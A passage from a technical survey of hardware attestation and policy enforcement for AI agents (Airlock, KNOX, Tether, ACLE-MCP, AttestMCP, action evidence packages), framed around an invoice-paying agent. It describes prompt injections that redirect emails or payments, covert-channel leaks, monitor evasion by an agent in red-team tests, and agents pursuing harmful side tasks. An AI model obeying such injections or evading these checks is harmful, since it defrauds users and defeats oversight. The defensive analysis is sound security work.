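| Network-heavy | 104.3 s | 114.1 s | 16.5 s | 25.9 s |
| All | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | 15.5 s | 20.7 s |

Tasks took 7% longer on average with Airlock. Local processing took 33% longer, but waiting for the language model accounted for over 70% of the total time in both systems. The disk-heavy tasks appeared faster with Airlock because the agent happened to take fewer steps on them, 7.7 on average instead of 8.7. Across all tasks, local processing time per step rose 28%, from 1.54 to 1.97 seconds.

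These figures exclude the ledger. Turning it on raised the mean task time from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds. Each new encrypted connection had to wait about 259 milliseconds for Microsoft's service, and the average task opened 14.6 connections, which accounts for about 3.8 seconds. Recording file accesses added less than a tenth of a second per task. The team did not check whether the agent's answers were correct in either system.

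Data moved through the socket device at 4.1 to 13.5 gigabits per second, 51% to 70% slower than between two processes in one machine. The board's network card handles only 2.5 gigabits per second, so it would limit most downloads before the socket device did. Very short messages travelled slightly faster than in the comparison system. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14%. The exception, a small write that had to reach the disk before the program could continue, took 2.5 times as long.

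The resources needed to run two confidential virtual machines for each agent may matter more than these delays. Bodea and colleagues judged even one per agent impractical for a cloud with thousands of agents. In the benchmark, the Airlock machine had a gigabyte of memory and one of the three available processor cores, and the task times exclude setup. This overhead would probably be acceptable for a contractor with one long-running agent per customer, but might not be for a service that starts a new agent for every invoice.

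Airlock would also need substantial changes to run on other processors. Abdollahi and colleagues think Intel could support the design by extending TDX's firmware. They expect more difficulty with AMD and suggest using its privilege levels instead, as Omega does.

### What Airlock excludes

Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks and flaws in the processor or firmware. The host can also slow or stop either machine, so the contractor could prevent a payment but not forge one.

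CCA protects memory but not stored files. In the prototype, the Airlock machine loads its root file system from a disk partition. Without further protection, someone with access to the disk could restore an old payee list or perhaps replace the supervisor before startup. The team tried adding ShieldFS, a file system that encrypts data and detects when someone has restored an older version. This cut the speed of large reads from 112 to 14 megabytes per second, mainly because the board lacks the encryption hardware that current Arm processors have.

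An agent working with the contractor could also still leak data through hidden routes. The workload machine contacts the host when it reads the settings of its virtual devices, and the agent could encode information in the values or timing of these contacts. It could also signal by varying how heavily it uses the processor. The agent could leak the contents of invoices by either method, but not the bank's real key unless a reply had exposed it.

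Airlock also does not prevent misuse of permitted services. If the policy lets the agent send email through the company's mail provider, a hijacked agent can send the company's invoices to a competitor. The supervisor would add the real mail password to the request, and the ledger would record a permitted connection.

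## KNOX and Tether: deriving a policy for each task and proving a policy correct

Airlock can't stop an agent from misusing its email access because the policy has to cover everything the agent might need to do. A policy for a single request could be much narrower. If the user wants a summary sent to the auditor, the policy could permit one email, to the auditor's address. But then every request needs its own policy, and a verifier has to accept policies that nobody reviewed in advance.

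*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) has a language model write these policies inside the attested environment. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses one general policy for all tasks and proves mathematically that it has certain properties.

### Evidence for a regulator

KNOX is meant for the regulatory sandboxes that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes a sandbox as a limited period in which a company develops and tests an AI system under a plan agreed with the authority, before putting it on the market. The authority then writes an exit report on the activities and results. Article 57 of the Act lets companies use this report to help show that they comply (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). National authorities have until 2 August 2027 to establish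 at least one sandbox (the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

The Act does not specify a technology for checking what an AI system did during its tests. A regulator that relies on the company's own logs has to trust the company, as the bank has to trust the contractor, and the company may not want to hand over its model. KNOX runs the agent's models on an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. It gives regulators a signed record of each run without revealing the models' weights, and several regulators can check the same record independently.

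### Writing the policy before the agent reads anything

KNOX divides the agent into a planner and an executor, both language models. The planner receives the user's prompt and the tools' descriptions, but not the tools' results. The executor proposes tool calls and receives their results, so an injected instruction can reach only the executor. A policy engine, which Duddu and colleagues call the attested reference monitor, checks each proposed call.

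For every prompt, KNOX produces a manifest containing a plan and a set of guards:

$$(p,\ C,\ R,\ \text{stop}) \longmapsto (\mathcal{T},\ \Gamma)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $C$ lists the parameters and system calls of each tool, $R$ is the applicable regulations, and "stop" is the conditions for ending the run. The plan $\mathcal{T} = \langle e_1, \dots, e_n \rangle$ is an ordered list of tool calls. $\Gamma$ contains four kinds of guard:

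- The trajectory guard allows a tool call $\alpha$ only if $H(\alpha) = H(e_j)$, where $e_j$ is the next call in the plan. The tool, its arguments and its position must all match.
- The system-call guard limits what the executor's process can ask of the operating system's kernel, such as opening a file or a network connection.
- The stop guard ends the run when it reaches a time or resource limit, or when someone interrupts it.
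- The regulation guard checks whether a disclosure of personal data would violate the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, or HIPAA, a US law on health records.

The trajectory, system-call and stop guards are exact checks that use no language model, but the regulation guard depends on a model as a judge. The policy engine represents each disclosure by its sender, its recipient, the person the data is about, the type of data and the terms of the transfer. For example, a hospital's agent might send a patient's lab results to an insurer for payment. If the recipient were a marketing company, a different part of HIPAA would apply, which could change whether the disclosure is allowed.

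The judge labels each disclosure compliant, non-compliant or not applicable, and the policy engine blocks only the non-compliant ones. A person is supposed to review those labelled not applicable, but the engine does not hold them back, so a non-compliant disclosure mislabelled as not applicable is still released.

### A permitted call and a blocked one

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise `report.csv` and email the summary to the auditor. In an example manifest that Duddu and colleagues print, the plan has two calls:

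1. `Terminal.Execute`, with the command "summarize report.csv"
2. `Gmail.SendEmail`, with the recipient auditor@acme.com

The executor proposes the terminal command. Its hash matches the planned hash, so the policy engine runs the tool and moves on to position 2.

Suppose the file contains a hidden instruction to send the report to another address, and the executor follows it. The new address changes the hash, so the engine blocks the email, records the attempt and stays at position 2. The executor can still send the auditor's email, but it can't repeat the terminal command because that call is no longer next in the plan.

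A tool can also do harm without another tool call, because a program it starts can make system calls that bypass the policy engine. KNOX therefore sets limits in the kernel before any tool runs. The Linux feature seccomp blocks system calls not on the manifest's list, Landlock restricts file paths, and resource limits cap the number of processes and the size of files.

The list includes every system call that any tool in the plan needs, and it applies for the whole run. In the example, Gmail needs network connections, so a malicious program started from the terminal could also open one and send out the report without using the email tool. Running each tool in its own process with its own list would prevent this.

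### One quote for a whole run

KNOX records the manifest, and each call, check, result and refusal, as nodes in what Duddu and colleagues call an attested execution graph. With one agent, the graph is a simple chain. If the planner divides the work among several agents, each gets its own branch. KNOX hashes the content of every node and adds the hashes to a running value in order:

$$m_i = H(\text{payload}_i), \qquad c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, seq_i \,\|\, m_i), \qquad c_0 = H(\emptyset)$$

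where $seq_i$ is the node's sequence number. In the example, the nodes might be the manifest, the terminal call, its check, its result, the email call, its failed check and the refusal. The final value $c_7$ depends on all seven and on their order, so deleting the refusal would change it, as in Airlock's ledger.

Anyone can calculate a consistent chain for a run that never happened, so the final value needs a signature from the hardware. At the end of the run, KNOX requests a TDX quote that contains

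$$H(c_N,\ s,\ pk)$$

where $s$ is a hash of the graph's shape and $pk$ is the public half of a signing key created inside the confidential virtual machine. KNOX uses this key to sign the individual checks. One quote therefore covers the whole run, however many tool calls it contains. A separate attestation, made before the run, ties the manifest to the prompt.

A regulator then makes five checks:

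1. It verifies the TDX quote and the GPU's evidence, and confirms that they match the record.
2. It recalculates the chain from the nodes.
3. It compares the hashes of the planner's, executor's and judge's weights with those of the models the company claims to have used.
4. It compares every permitted call with the plan and confirms that every failed check led to a refusal.
5. It recalculates $s$ and looks for missing or extra checks and branches.

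These checks would expose an altered record, but they wouldn't show whether a company ran the same test 50 times and submitted the best run. The protocol has no nonce from the regulator, and if someone kills the process before the end, KNOX loses the whole record. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the prompts, adding a nonce to each and asking the company to account for every prompt.

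### Results on TDX and the H100

Duddu and colleagues took 40 toolkits with 333 tools from InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, and created 400 test cases, ten for each toolkit. The planner was Qwen3.5-9B, and the executors were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-14B. The tools returned placeholder replies instead of sending real emails or running real searches.

| Guard | How it decides | Violations blocked | Permitted actions allowed |
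|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Compares hashes | 100% | 100% |
| System call | Compares with a list | 100% | 100% |
| Stop | Tests fixed conditions | 100% | 100% |
| Regulation | Asks a language model | 81.8% to 100% | 90% to 96% |

The regulation guard caught every non-compliant disclosure when Llama or Ministral was the executor, but missed nearly one in five when Gemma was.

The system-call guard needed both of its layers. In a set of 100 cases, the policy engine alone stopped 74%. It caught all the violations routed through it, but only 48% of those that a tool made internally. The kernel limits stopped the rest.

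The trajectory guard's perfect score follows from its design, since a hash either matches or doesn't. Duddu and colleagues scored each action against the manifest, so if the planner wrote a bad plan, enforcing it still counted as correct.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested how often small models write bad policies, using 15 open models, including KNOX's planner. When Qwen3.5-9B wrote a list of privileges for itself, 74 of 929 attacks succeeded. When it wrote a graph of tool calls in advance, which is closer to KNOX's plan, 6 succeeded, but the agent completed only 36.4% of its tasks under attack, compared with 84.4% when it had no defence. Xu and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning mode, which KNOX's planner uses, so KNOX's plans may be better. None of the 15 models had more than 35 billion parameters, so the results are also weak evidence about the strongest models.

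KNOX's attestation took very little time. A hardware quote took about 4 milliseconds. With all four guards on, the added work took at most 0.083% of the running time with one agent and 0.419% with several. Any one guard on its own took at most 0.699%. These percentages exclude the judge's inference time and the overhead of running models inside a TEE, which Duddu and colleagues estimate at under 7% based on earlier benchmarks.

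They suggest that regulators could require the share of blocked actions to stay below a threshold. But that share depends heavily on the test prompts, and a block may result from a planner's mistake rather than an attack.

### Arguments that the planner cannot know

Suppose someone tells the invoice agent to pay the invoice that arrived this morning. The planner can schedule one call to read the mail and another to pay, but it cannot calculate the hash of the payment because the account number and amount are in the invoice, which it has not read.

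The printed manifest has the same gap. Its email call has a recipient but no text, because the text is the summary, which doesn't exist yet. Duddu and colleagues don't explain how the policy engine handles this. If it hashes the complete email, even the correct email fails the check. If it hashes only the arguments in the manifest, the text goes unchecked, and an injected instruction could make the agent include confidential data. The tests don't show which happens, because the tools returned placeholders.

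A fixed recipient limits the damage in that example, but leaving out the arguments of a payment would defeat the purpose of the check. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a similar case, in which a user's approval of a reply permits the next email whatever it contains. An injected instruction makes the agent send a message containing private data, which uses up the approval, and the monitor then refuses the real reply. A fraudulent payment could replace the planned one in the same way.

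Letting the planner revise its plan after reading the invoice would expose it to injection. When Xu and colleagues let their planner add actions after reading tool results, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded, compared with none before. Their system, CapLite, instead leaves a placeholder for the missing argument. Ordinary code later extracts candidate values from the tool results, and the model picks one. For arguments such as accounts and amounts, the code keeps only candidates that appear in the user's request and checks the chosen value again before the call runs. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but agents completed 29.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 50.2% without a defence. The user never typed the supplier's account number, so CapLite would have to ask for confirmation before every such payment.

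Missing information can also affect the choice of tools. In an example from *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026), an email links to an online document that contains the real booking details. Nothing in the prompt shows that the agent needs this document, so a policy derived from the prompt alone is unlikely to permit access to it, and the policy can't grant access later.

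Under one strict rule, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted material. Dongol proves that, for every plan, injected calls then reveal nothing that the plan itself would not have revealed. The machine-checked proof assumes, among other things, that each injection makes a single call. An agent that summarises mail can work under this rule, but the invoice agent cannot, because it has to pay after reading untrusted material.

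For payments, combining a plan with standing rules seems better. The manifest could fix the sequence as one invoice read followed by one payment, while the payee list and the 5,000-euro limit restrict the payment's arguments. An injected instruction could then redirect the payment only to another approved supplier, and could not add a second payment.

### Why the quote does not show that the filters were installed

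A TDX quote includes a launch measurement and several runtime registers, which software can extend in the same way as a TPM's. In KNOX these cover the guest's kernel and initial file system. KNOX installs the seccomp and Landlock filters later, separately for each prompt. The attested manifest lists the permitted system calls, but this isn't evidence that the kernel is enforcing the list. If a bug silently prevented the filters from being installed, the quote would look the same.

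Duddu and colleagues acknowledge this and propose extending a runtime register with a hash of the filters that KNOX applies. Elsewhere they write that verifiers can confirm offline that the kernel enforced the policy. Without the hash, a verifier would have to infer enforcement from KNOX's code by establishing that no tool can run until the filters are in place, and the measurements would have to cover that code.

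The filters also depend on a kernel that the agent shares with the policy engine. KNOX puts the planner, executor and engine in one confidential virtual machine, so an agent that took over the kernel could remove the filters and write false records. Airlock's separate machines are designed to withstand this attack.

### Tether: the same command with two verdicts

KNOX's evidence shows where a policy came from, but someone still has to judge whether the policy is correct. Reading it may be enough for a plan with two calls, but not for dozens of rules that affect one another. Tether, from researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, applies machine-checked proofs to this problem. It controls coding agents, which can run any command in a terminal.

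Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that may read a sensitive inventory file but must not send it outside the company. The agent runs three commands:

1. It uploads a harmless report to GitHub.
2. It copies the inventory over the report.
3. It uploads the report again.

Commands 1 and 3 are identical, but the policy should allow only the first. OpenShell's rules, which Airlock relies on, would allow both because they don't take earlier actions into account. Tether's policy is stateful, so its decisions can depend on earlier actions. It keeps a confidentiality label for every file, which can be Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret. The copy in step 2 changes the report's label from Public to Sensitive, and the policy blocks uploads of sensitive files. Data keeps its label however many times it is copied.

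Tether runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, records the system calls and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy. It does this because it can't predict a command's effects from its text, since a short command may start a long script. It translates what it observes into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading, and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows the actions, Tether applies the file changes and sends the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

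This translation deliberately overestimates data flow. If a script reads file A and then writes file B, Tether assumes that B contains data from A, even if the two are unrelated.

### A proof for sequences of any length

Testing can cover only a finite number of action sequences. Sistla and colleagues instead prove statements of the form

$$\forall \bar{a}:\ \neg\,\text{bad}\big(\text{exec}_\Pi(S_0, \bar{a})\big)$$

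In words, if the system starts in state $S_0$ and the agent attempts any finite sequence of actions $\bar{a}$ under policy $\Pi$, the system never reaches a bad state.

A daily limit on payments shows how such a proof works. Let $t$ be the total paid so far today, and let the policy allow a payment of $x$ euros only if $t + x \le 20{,}000$. A state is bad if $t > 20{,}000$ and good otherwise. The day starts in a good state, with $t = 0$. If the current state is good and the policy allows a payment, the new total is at most 20,000 by the policy's condition. If the policy refuses, the total doesn't change. No single step can lead from a good state to a bad one, so no sequence of steps of any length can either.

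Sistla and colleagues' proofs for Tether also use induction, although Tether does not track payments. One proof shows that Secret data never enters the agent's context. Data can enter the context only when the agent reads a file or receives a network response, and the policy refuses both when the data is labeled Secret.

They write the policies and proofs in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. A language model drafts each proof and Lean accepts it only if every step is valid, so nobody has to trust the model. The policy for their experiments has 24 rules, and they proved seven properties of it. Besides the one about Secret data, they proved, for example, that Sensitive data goes only to local machines or the application's own services, and that an agent cannot gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data.

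### Tests on coding agents

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, in which coding agents either did ordinary work or also pursued a harmful side task. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. Most false alarms came from agents editing protected system files when the task had not asked them to. Another 17 came from broad searches that opened secret files whose contents the agents did not use.

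In a comparison test, Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews commands, stopped 91.6% of the harmful runs and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. When given Tether's policy as text, the model raised fewer false alarms than Tether (3.5%) but stopped only 89.2% of the harmful runs.

Tether's 100% covers only runs in which it could observe and model every action. The team excluded runs with background processes or database queries, though a stricter policy can block those actions. No policy of this kind can detect an agent that writes malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit. By the team's count, 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest's runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena's would need a language model to inspect their content. The team also refined the rules using runs from the benchmarks, so false alarms could be more common on unfamiliar tasks.

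### Combining the proof with attestation

Tether doesn't use attestation, and its users have to trust the operating system of the machine it runs on. If it ran in a confidential virtual machine, the bank could download the policy and its proof, check the proof with Lean on its own computer, and add the policy's hash to its reference values. A matching quote would then show that the contractor's machine had loaded a policy with the proved properties. The bank's reviewers would need to understand only the statement of each property, which is usually much shorter than the policy's rules.

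In Tether's prototype, Lean runs the same definition that the proofs are about, which avoids the risk of mistranslation that Omega's policy compiler brings. It also addresses a different gap from the one Omega's protocol proof addresses, since that proof assumes the policy engine works.

The properties are only as useful as the labels and lists they refer to. The default labels in Sistla and colleagues' paper mark `/etc/shadow`, the Linux file that stores hashed passwords, as Internal. Their rules let Internal data go to any host on the approved list, which by default includes every host. Unless the company sets stricter values, an agent with administrator rights could upload the password hashes without violating any of the seven properties. The measurement therefore has to include each task's labels and lists as well as the shared rules.

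The proof also starts from the 11 kinds of action, after Tether has translated the system calls, so it doesn't cover the translation. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) limits its Lean proofs in the same way and separately assumes that the kernel's monitoring catches every relevant event. Sistla and colleagues tested their translation with randomly generated file operations and with an AI agent instructed to get past the monitor. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they fixed the gaps it exposed. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name. If the translation misses a copy, a file has the wrong label, and a correct policy then allows the upload. The measurement of a version with this gap would match its reference value, and Lean would still accept the proof.

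The daily payment limit would have similar weak points. If the engine misread "12.500", it would add 12.50 to the total while the bank paid out 12,500. If the contractor could restart the machine and reset the total to zero, the agent could spend another 20,000 euros the same day. The theorem would still be true in both cases, because it concerns the numbers the policy receives and a single unbroken sequence of actions.

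Tether can trace system calls only on its own machine, so it cannot follow data through remote services. An agent might store sensitive data in a remote database and fetch it later with another command. Tether would detect one connection going out and another coming in, but not that both carried the same data. It can block sensitive data from reaching the database, or block all database connections, but it has no evidence of what the remote software does.

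## ACLE-MCP: extending attestation to remote tool servers

Other policy engines have the same limitation. Omega's, for example, checks a tool call's name and arguments, then passes the call to a server that somebody else may run. Suppose the invoice agent pays through a payment company's tool server, which forwards each order to the bank. The contractor reviewed the server's code in March. In June, an intruder at the payment company changes the code so that it replaces the supplier's account number with another. The agent's call still specifies an approved payee and 1,840 euros, so the policy engine correctly allows it.

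The bank could catch this swap by comparing the order with the policy engine's own quoted record. But a server that sends mail or stores documents can also do harm by copying what it receives without altering it. Postmark, an email company, reported that an impostor published a package called postmark-mcp, built trust over 15 versions, and then added code in version 1.0.16 that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. Users could at least have inspected that package because it was downloadable, but they have no copy of a remote server's code.

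Harmless changes to tool servers are so common that a harmful one is hard to notice. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public registry for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so it cannot show when a tool's behaviour changes.

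### What a lease binds

Remote tool servers can control access with OAuth, a standard under which a client receives a token that lets it use a service. The token doesn't identify the software that will handle a later call. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "post-authorization execution trust gap". In the paper's example, an agent has permission to update a support ticket, T-17, and its token remains valid even though the provider rolls the server back to a version with a known vulnerability before the call arrives.

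ACLE-MCP adds a capability lease, a short-lived signed permission to make one limited call to a server in a particular state. Four parties are involved:

- The host runs the agent and sets the limits of each call.
- The verifier checks evidence about the tool server's software.
- The lease issuer signs the lease. It is separate from the service that issues OAuth tokens.
- The execution gate stands in front of the tool on the provider's side and checks the lease before the tool runs.

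The gate may admit a call only under this condition:

$$\text{Allow} \Rightarrow \text{OAuthOK} \wedge \text{FreshWorkload} \wedge \text{WithinBounds}$$

In words, the client must have access, the server must be running acceptable software according to recent evidence, and the call must stay within its limits. The lease connects the three:

$$\text{lease} = \text{Issue}(I,\ AR,\ \text{sender},\ \text{expiry},\ pid_H,\ pid_P)$$

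Here $I$ is the set of limits on the tool, the operation, the object it acts on, the arguments, the side effects and any other services the server may contact. $AR$ is the verifier's signed result, which identifies the server and its state. "Sender" is the client's key, so a thief who copies the lease cannot use it. The last two values identify the host's and provider's policy versions. The issuer grants only what both policies allow and issues no lease if the policies conflict.

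A lease ends at its expiry time or, if it is single-use, after one call. The gate also refuses a lease when the verifier's result is too old. Ding and colleagues suggest invalidating authority when the server's software changes, but they don't specify how the gate would learn of the change.

### One payment from request to result

If the contractor's policy engine acts for the host, the 1,840-euro payment goes through these steps:

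1. The policy engine allows the payment and sets the limits: the payment tool, this account, at most 1,840 euros, one payment, and the bank as the only service the server may contact.
2. The verifier obtains evidence from the tool server, checks its signature, nonce and measurements, and signs a result with an expiry time.
3. The lease issuer checks the OAuth token, the limits and the verifier's result, then signs a lease tied to the policy engine's key.
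4. The policy engine sends the request with the token, the lease and a proof that it holds the key.
5. The gate checks all three. It also confirms that the verifier's result is recent and names the same server as the lease, that nobody has already used the lease, and that the request is within the limits.
6. The payment tool runs and produces a receipt, which covers the lease, the request, the verifier's result and a hash of the outcome. The gate checks the receipt and returns the outcome.

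If a check in step 5 fails, the tool never runs. A faulty receipt in step 6 comes too late to stop the payment, though it gives the contractor a reason to investigate.

The key in step 4 can also help with complete mediation. If the contractor keeps the key in a separate confidential virtual machine, as Airlock does with credentials, a hijacked agent cannot produce the proof and so cannot call the payment tool directly.

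Ding and colleagues write that the gate consumes the lease before the tool runs, but their printed algorithm marks a single-use lease as used only afterwards. In that order, two copies of a payment request arriving together could both pass step 5, and the supplier would be paid twice. A gate should therefore reserve the lease before it starts the tool.

### Who controls the gate

The threat model lets an attacker control the tool's application, its configuration or a service behind it. The attacker can also replay old credentials and swap the server after authorisation. Ding and colleagues trust the verifier, the lease issuer, the gate and the part of the host that sets the limits. They also assume that no request can reach the tool without passing through the gate.

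The last two assumptions are demanding, because the provider controls both the gate and the network around it. An intruder who reached only the payment application would still face the gate, but a dishonest payment company could remove it. Ding and colleagues mention that a provider could build the gate as a wrapper in a confidential-computing environment. If the server's quote covered the gate as well as the tool, the verifier could check both, and the contractor would have to take less on trust.

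The services that a tool calls also pose a difficulty, because the gate can restrict only the connections that the provider declares or that pass through a monitored route. If the payment server calls a fraud-screening service, that service needs its own lease or a place on the permitted list. Forough and colleagues say the general problem of combining attestations along such a chain is unsolved.

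### What the tests covered

Ding and colleagues built the verifier, lease issuer, gate and tool as separate Python programs. In the main tests they simulated the OAuth tokens, the evidence about the server and the proof of the key. One separate test used real tokens from Keycloak, an open-source login server, and another checked quotes from a software TPM. Those quotes did not cover every claim about the tool server, so the prototype has no complete link from hardware to tool.

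One set of tests covered four kinds of ordinary task, such as summarising files and reporting from a database, and six kinds of attack, each run ten times in five configurations. The last column gives the time within which 95% of permitted ordinary requests finished.

| Configuration | What it checks | Attacks blocked | 95th-percentile time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth only | Access token | 0% | 12.20 ms |
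| Attestation on connection | Token, and server state once | 0% | 17.30 ms |
| Stateful least privilege | Tool, arguments, order of calls, declared services | 83.3% | 11.06 ms |
| Capability only | Short-lived permission with limits on the request | 66.7% | 11.57 ms |
| ACLE-MCP | All of the lease's conditions | 100% | 15.34 ms |

All five configurations completed every ordinary task. The table is weak evidence for attestation, because stateful least privilege blocked five of the six kinds of attack without attestation. Most of the attacks misused a call, for example by choosing the wrong tool or reversing two steps, and ordinary checks on the request can catch such misuse.

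In a second, more informative experiment, the team removed one part of ACLE-MCP at a time and repeated 190 attacks. The full system blocked them all. Without attestation and the check that ties a lease to a server, 30 attacks succeeded, all involving compromised, substituted or mismatched servers. Without the proof of the key, 20 succeeded through stolen tokens or transferred leases. The researchers wrote the attacks with these checks in mind, so the results confirm that each check works as designed but are weaker evidence of how well the system would stop an attacker who looks for a way around the gate.

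ACLE-MCP increased the 95th-percentile time by 3.14 milliseconds, or 25.7%. Differences of a millisecond or two are probably noise, because the comparison used 40 requests per configuration and stateful least privilege was faster than OAuth alone despite doing more work. The measured increase also excludes the time that real hardware quotes would add.

### Once per connection or at every call

Checking a server when the agent connects is simpler, but the server can change between the check and the call. Ding and colleagues tested this by varying the maximum age of the verifier's result. With a limit of 50 milliseconds, the system blocked every attack that exploited the interval. It blocked 60% at 500 milliseconds and none at 5 seconds.

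A 50-millisecond limit may be impractical on real hardware. Generating a quote took about 98 milliseconds in the *Proof-of-Guardrail* tests, so if the limit ran from the request, the evidence would expire before the quote was ready.

ACLE-MCP therefore adjusts the check to the risk of each call. A low-risk read needs only OAuth, a medium-risk call needs a lease but can reuse a recent result from the verifier, and a high-risk call needs fresher evidence and a shorter or single-use lease. The invoice agent could look up exchange rates under the first rule and make payments under the last. The lookup still carries some risk, since an altered server could return an injected instruction along with the rate.

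Checking at every call also requires up-to-date reference values. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of changing tool servers, found that 54.6% of the tools it first recorded had since been modified or withdrawn. If the payment company releases an update before the verifier has approved the update's measurement, every payment stops. A verifier that automatically approved each new release would prevent this, but it would also approve a malicious release.

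### AttestMCP and valid signatures on unwanted calls

AttestMCP instead adds certificates and message authentication to the protocol itself. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) propose in *Breaking the Protocol* that companies such as Anthropic and JetBrains run authorities that certify what each server may do. Every message carries a timestamp, a nonce and an HMAC (a hash computed with a secret key) so the recipient can detect forged, altered or replayed messages.

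AttestMCP certificates rely on proof of identity, such as control of a domain name or a package account. Forough and colleagues list AttestMCP as TEE-backed, but despite its name, it does not measure the server's software, so the intruder at the payment company could change the server's code without invalidating its certificate. The example certificate lasts a year, and the proposed target for emergency revocation is four hours, whereas an ACLE-MCP lease can expire after a single call.

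In 847 attack scenarios with three models from 2024, AttestMCP reduced attack success from 52.8% to 12.4%. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 once the client had cached the certificate. The largest fall, from 61.3% to 8.7%, was for attacks that spread from one server to another. But Maloyan and Namiot report the same 8.7% for a setting that forbids all data flow between servers. Agents completed only 61.8% of tasks in that setting, instead of 94.2%. They report 31.7% attack success for AttestMCP's default, which asks the user to approve each flow. The overall reduction may therefore depend on a stricter setting than most users would tolerate.

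A later version, in Maloyan (2026), *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, computes a signature for each call as

$$\sigma = \text{HMAC}\big(K,\ \text{session} \,\|\, \text{tool} \,\|\, H(\text{arguments})\big)$$

where $K$ is a key that the client keeps outside the model's context. A compromised server doesn't have $K$, so it cannot forge a call in the client's name. But it doesn't need to forge one if it can persuade the agent to make the call. When a hidden instruction in an invoice leads the agent to pay a fraudster, the call passes through the genuine client and, in Maloyan's words, "still receives a valid signature".

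Maloyan therefore adds a table of permitted tools and arguments, which the client fixes before the agent reads any untrusted material. For the invoice agent, the table could permit the payment tool only for listed accounts and amounts up to 5,000 euros. The fraudster's account is not listed, so the call would fail despite its valid signature. An injected payment to another approved supplier would still succeed. Checking the table and the signature took less than 0.1 milliseconds per call.

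ACLE-MCP needs the same protection because Ding and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model. If the host copied a lease's limits from the agent's proposed call, the lease would list the fraudster's account and the payment would pass every check at the gate. The policy engine therefore has to approve the payment before anyone requests a lease for it.

### Tools that cannot attest

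Many useful tools offer no hardware evidence, and Forough and colleagues note that no standard yet exists for tool servers to supply it. When a server has no certificate, AttestMCP lets the client accept it after a warning, ask the user each time, or reject it. Maloyan and Namiot expect that if most servers remain uncertified, users will choose the first option and lose most of the benefit.

A client can restrict which tools an agent calls on an unattested server. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) connects an agent to Google's Gmail server, which publishes no attestation document in Metere's format. A locally signed file lists the tools the agent may use, such as those for searching mail and creating a draft. If an injected instruction tells the agent to use a tool that deletes everything, the client refuses the call before sending anything to the server. However, Google can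 still change what the permitted tools do.

Testing can reveal some of these changes. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) records a trusted server's answers to a set of test requests and later compares its new answers with them. Over eleven weeks, 7 of 59 real tools changed their responses even though users had pinned the version number. In a trial with an agent, the comparison reduced the tasks affected by altered tools from 15 of 16 to 9. Two altered tools always passed because none of the stored requests triggered the difference. The method also cannot detect a server that answers correctly while copying the data elsewhere, and test requests are poorly suited to a tool that moves real money.

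If the contractor runs the tool itself, it can limit the data the tool can steal. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) starts fresh copies of a tool for each call and gives each copy only the data that its destination may receive. It reports no detected leaks in 153 attack runs. The contractor can't control a remote server this way, so it can only send the server less data, for example a currency code instead of the whole invoice.

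For payments through a server that cannot attest, the contractor could also ask the bank to hold each order until the policy engine confirms it over a separate connection. The engine would compare the account and amount the bank received with those the engine had approved, so it would detect a swapped account number before the money moved.

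## Action evidence packages and TRACE: tying records of actions to hardware evidence

The bank's checks described so far take place around the time of a payment. But suppose the company disputes a payment six months later, saying its agent should never have paid that account. The bank then needs evidence of what the agent did, which rules applied and which software was running, and the contractor has had six months to change its files.

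### Why a signed log is still the contractor's account

Signing the log and chaining its entries with hashes does not help the bank here, because the contractor has the signing key and can rewrite the whole log.

The log may also have been false from the start. Sokolov describes an operator that has told a regulator it runs a particular audited model. If the operator swaps the model or disables a safety filter, its software can keep producing well-formed entries with valid signatures.

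### Binding an outcome to a quote

Sokolov calls the signed record of an agent's action an action evidence package (AEP). For the invoice agent, an AEP would contain an identifier for the payment, the invoice data, the tool call, the person or policy engine that authorised it, and the outcome.

Output binding ties this record to the state of the machine. In the quote's data field, Sokolov's protocol puts

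$$q = H(\text{outcome}) \,\|\, n$$

where $n$ is a nonce from the verifier. Six months later, the bank can recalculate $q$ from the AEP and its own copy of the nonce. If the contractor has changed the account number in the outcome, the two values differ. The bank must have sent the nonce at the time of the payment, because nobody can add one to an old quote. Where that is impractical, the protocol can use a timestamp, or an identifier that a shared service changes at regular intervals.

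The TPM signs whatever outcome the software supplies. If the software pays 18,400 euros and reports 1,840, the TPM still produces a genuine quote for the false record. The bank therefore has to rely on the register values to show that software it trusts wrote the record. It also has to know that no other program on the machine could have requested the quote.

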